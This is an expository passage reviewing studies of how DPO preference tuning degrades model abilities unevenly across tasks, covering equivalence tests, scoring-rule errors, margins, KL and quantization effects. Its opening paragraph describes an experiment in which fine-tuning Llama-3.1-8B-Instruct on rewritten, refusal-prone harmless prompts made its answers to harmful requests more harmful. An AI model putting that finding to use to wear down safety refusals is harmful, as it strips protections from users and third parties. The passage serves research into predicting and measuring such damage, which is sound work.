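Predicting the direction of change requires a measure tied to a particular behaviour. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) uses the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to a fixed refusal text after each training prompt. The researchers rewrote 100 harmless prompts at four levels to vary how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused them, from 6% at the lowest level to 88% at the highest. They then trained the model to answer the rewritten prompts with the original helpful answers. The more likely the model had been to refuse these prompts, the more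 harmful its answers to harmful requests became. Training on the original prompts left the harmfulness score almost unchanged (1.01 before, 1.00 after). The experiment used one model and one seed, but the measure showed before training began that refusal of harmful requests was at risk.

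## Uneven damage across tasks in one DPO study

DPO can also change a model's abilities very unevenly. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, ran the same DPO training eight times. Performance on one task barely changed, while accuracy on another fell by 30 percentage points. The "alignment tax" in the title is the ability a model loses when developers train it to behave as they want.

### The training runs and the three tasks

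Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions about the filings that US companies make to their financial regulator. The reference model had been through SFT on 862 examples written by GPT-4o-mini. DPO then used 549 preference pairs of two kinds:

- In 378 style pairs, the chosen response was an analysis of roughly 200 words. The rejected one was a shortened version without the numbers, dates and section references.
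- In 171 tool pairs, the chosen response called the right software tool, and the rejected one gave the same arguments to a wrong tool.

The loss used average log-probabilities per token with a beta of 0.5, plus an SFT term on the chosen responses. Each run lasted 180 steps, with eight pairs per step. Training changed only small matrices added to 8 of the model's 32 layers, which amounted to 0.034% of its parameters.

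The tuned models then answered 160 questions on each of three tasks, always choosing the most likely next token. For extraction, the model read a passage and gave the company's stock ticker, the section and the filing date. For JSON calls, it wrote a tool call in a fixed format. For routing, it replied with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. Only the JSON task appeared in the preference pairs.

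### Testing whether an ability is intact

A non-significant result in an ordinary significance test doesn't show that accuracy has stayed the same, because the test may have been too small to detect a real loss. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual alternative, two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses the smallest change that would matter, then uses one test to try to rule out a loss at least that large and the other to try to rule out a gain at least that large. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the two scores count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the chosen bounds.

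Yuan set the bounds at 5 percentage points either way. With eight seeds, the interval is

$$\bar\Delta \pm 1.895\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{8}}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $s$ its standard deviation across seeds. For extraction, $s$ was 2.28, so the interval extends 1.53 points on each side of −0.55. A second interval allows for the choice of questions, by resampling the 160 items. To pass, a task needed both intervals inside the bounds, and at least seven of the eight seeds had to be within 5 points individually.

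| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | 90% interval, seeds | 90% interval, questions | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| JSON calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

Neither interval includes zero, so JSON call accuracy did fall, and the loss could be slightly larger than 5 points. Most of the new errors were wrong tickers, and five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 errors across the eight runs.

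Yuan wrote the analysis plan after pilot runs with two of the seeds and before running the other six. The plan has no independent timestamp. Without the two pilot seeds, the changes are −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50 points, and the three verdicts stay the same.

The number of questions such a test needs depends on how often the two models disagree about individual questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes this point about models with compressed weights, where a small net change often hides many changes in opposite directions. It applies here too. Across 1,280 extraction answers, DPO turned 22 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. That is a disagreement rate of 2.9%, about five times the net change. If there is no true change, the number of questions that gives one tuned model an 80% chance of passing is roughly

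$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,p}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the disagreement rate and $m$ the bound, both as fractions. With bounds of 5 points, extraction needs about 100 questions, so 160 was enough. Bounds of 2 points would have needed about 620.

Singh uses 0.842, which is right when only one of the two tests could fail. With no true change, either could fail, so the value should be 1.282, as in Lakens. The item counts in Singh's tables therefore give about a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%.

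### A scoring rule that produced a false collapse

In the pilot, one checkpoint seemed to have lost almost half its accuracy on extraction. The scoring program required an exact match, so it rejected "1" when the expected answer was "Item 1". Of 72 answers it marked wrong, 69 differed from the expected answer only in this way. Yuan wrote a rule that treats the two forms as the same and finalized it before the main runs. At the corresponding checkpoints in those runs, average extraction accuracy was 61.6% with exact matching and 98.8% with the new rule.

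A program that expects "Item 1" might fail when it receives "1", but this change in format was a different problem from misreading the passage. It also mostly went away, with the shorter form falling from 37% of answers at its peak to 9% at the end of training.

Other studies have found scoring errors as large as the routing loss:

- In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a misleading hint seemed to lower accuracy by 38.5 points. The scorer had rejected correct answers that ended with a source marker, which the prompt had asked for.
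- Singh changed only the rule for finding the answer in one model's existing outputs, and its score on grade-school mathematics went from 23.2% to 56.6%.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a false gain of 29.8 points for a fine-tuned model. The scorer took the last option mentioned, which penalised models that went on to explain why the other options were wrong.
- An untuned Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 in *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), although spot checks found correct reasoning, because it didn't reliably end with the required answer line.

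Preference tuning often changes how a model formats its answers, so comparisons before and after tuning are especially prone to this kind of error. Formatting changes can't explain most of the routing loss, because most of the final errors were valid labels that were wrong for the question.

### Margin growth and routing accuracy

Yuan saved checkpoints as the margin grew. The table gives averages over the eight seeds:

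| Margin | Routing accuracy | Invalid labels | Valid but wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Accuracy had already fallen by 8.6 points at the first checkpoint, after 20 steps. The largest drop came between margins of about 1 and 3, when the model began to output made-up labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Accuracy then rose slightly while the margin more than doubled. Over that period, the model output fewer made-up labels but increasingly output valid labels that were wrong for the example.

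The final margin also poorly predicted which runs were damaged most. Final routing accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%, and its correlation with the final margin was +0.39, so runs with larger margins tended to be slightly more accurate. With eight seeds, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

At least 96% of the margin at every checkpoint came from making the rejected responses less likely. By the end, their average log-probability had fallen by 14.2 nats per token, while that of the chosen responses had risen by 0.05. This doesn't establish what damaged routing. The SFT term could have contributed to the damage, because it kept training the model on long analyses and tool calls but not on routing labels. Its relative influence also grew with the margin. Yuan did no run without the SFT term, which would help identify the cause. A run with only the SFT term would also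 help.

Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its one-label answers are least like the long analyses that dominated the preference pairs. Three tasks are too few to test this. Routing's absence from the pairs can't fully explain the damage, since extraction was absent too. Familiar content may have helped extraction, as at least 81 of its 160 questions concerned a company and section that also appeared in the preference data.

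The preferences were also synthetic and easy to tell apart, and training updated very few weights in one small model. The losses may be much larger or smaller with human preferences, larger models or full fine-tuning.

### Log-probabilities and KL on the three tasks

DPO lowered the log-probability of the correct answers on all three tasks, by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for JSON calls and 1.47 for routing. The accuracy losses followed the same order but were not proportional to these drops. Log-probability fell 1.4 times as much for routing as for JSON calls, while accuracy fell almost nine times as much.

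The uneven damage may be partly due to how the falls in probability were spread across questions. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 nats per token across routing questions and about 0.6 across JSON questions. Many routing answers must therefore have changed little while others became extremely unlikely. A moderate fall on every question does less harm, because the correct token can lose a lot of probability and still be the most likely one.

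For extraction, Yuan also scored wrong answers in the correct format, with either the section or the ticker changed. Their log-probability fell by 0.34 to 0.47 nats per token, depending on the seed, compared with 0.10 to 0.23 for the correct answers. The correct answers' margin over these wrong answers therefore grew even though both became less likely, which fits the stable accuracy.

KL from the reference model stayed low, rising from 0.022 nats per token at the second checkpoint in the table to 0.082 at the end. But Yuan computed it only along the correct extraction answers, so the low figure doesn't show that KL fails to detect the damage to routing. The reference model answered 94% of routing questions correctly, so the correct labels are close to what it would write itself. The log-probability of those labels fell by 1.47 nats per token, which suggests that the forward KL on routing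 was large.

The figure shows that low drift on one task doesn't mean another task is undamaged. Two seeds had almost the same final KL on extraction, 0.089 and 0.092, but one had lost 17 points on routing and the other 45. Across all eight seeds, the correlation between KL on extraction and routing accuracy was only −0.10.

Measuring KL separately on each task might still have given a misleading ranking of the damage. The log-probability of JSON calls fell sharply, which suggests substantial drift on that task too, although accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

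### Margins at 4-bit and 16-bit precision

Yuan trained with QLoRA, which saves memory by rounding the original model's weights to 4 bits and freezing them. Each pass through the model expands the rounded weights and adds the output of a small 16-bit adapter, as *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the adapter can also learn to compensate for the rounding errors.

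Putting the same adapter on the original 16-bit weights therefore produces a different model. This is not the numerical mismatch between two programs that run identical weights. Yuan measured the final margins both ways, with the reference model at the same precision as the policy each time:

| Preference pairs | 4-bit margin | 16-bit margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, training | 8.12 | 2.47 | 3.3 |
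| Tool, training | 4.92 | 4.02 | 1.2 |
| Style, held out | 7.92 | 2.32 | 3.4 |
| Tool, held out | 4.75 | 3.87 | 1.2 |

Style pairs have the larger margin at 4 bits but the smaller one at 16 bits, so even the ranking depends on precision. The two kinds of pair differ in both length and content, and the study doesn't establish which causes the difference in margin.

Both sets of margins are correct, but only the 4-bit set describes the model used in the accuracy tests. The KL values and the falls of 0.15, 1.04 and 1.47 nats come from the 16-bit version. At 4 bits, the falls were 0.008, 0.22 and 1.59, though Yuan measured these from step 20 rather than from the start of DPO. Adapters can also lose accuracy when used at a different precision. In *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025), a single adapter shared across several low-precision versions of a model did much worse than adapters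 trained separately for each version.

### Margin and reasoning ability in other DPO runs

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) compared margin with ability by training three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each model's score on a short test item was the right answer's average log-probability minus a wrong answer's.

For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final margin and the score on logic items was −0.91, so choosing the run with the largest margin would have tended to yield a model that was worse at logic. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27. A larger margin therefore has no consistent relation to reasoning ability, even with the same training recipe.

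The correlation of −0.91 indicates a regular change, but not necessarily a large one, and Pollanen describes LLaMA's logic scores as "frozen" across the betas. There were also only three logic items, so one item can decide whether the model appears to reason correctly. For example, Mistral's score of +0.04 at a beta of 0.01 is the average of +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62.

The two studies also differ in that Yuan followed the margin as it grew at a fixed beta, while Pollanen compared finished runs at different betas. Beta can affect the margin and the logic score separately, so the correlation doesn't show that a growing margin damages reasoning. Pollanen calls a higher beta stronger "alignment pressure", although in DPO's derivation a higher beta holds the policy closer to the reference model. Mistral's margins didn't fit either description neatly, since they rose from 1.4 at the lowest beta to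 7.3 at 0.008, fell to 4.5 at 0.012, and reached 8.3 at the highest beta.

Pollanen also reports that the harm from a high beta persists after beta is lowered. Mistral scored −0.12 on logic after 200 steps at a beta of 0.02 and 200 more at 0.01, compared with +0.29 after 200 steps at 0.01 alone. But the model that started at 0.02 trained for twice as long, so the extra training could explain the difference. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would control for training length.

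The implicit reward of the chosen responses might be a better guide than the margin. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) tried 16 DPO configurations on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that handles customer-service tasks. Configurations that kept this reward positive did better on the tasks, while those with a negative reward led to severe forgetting despite larger margins. The preference pairs came from the same tasks Tang used for evaluation, so the comparison couldn't detect damage on other tasks.

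In Yuan's runs, the chosen responses' average log-ratio ended slightly above zero at 4 bits, so models that had lost 30 points on routing would have passed Tang's criterion. At 16 bits, the same adapters gave a value slightly below zero and would have failed.
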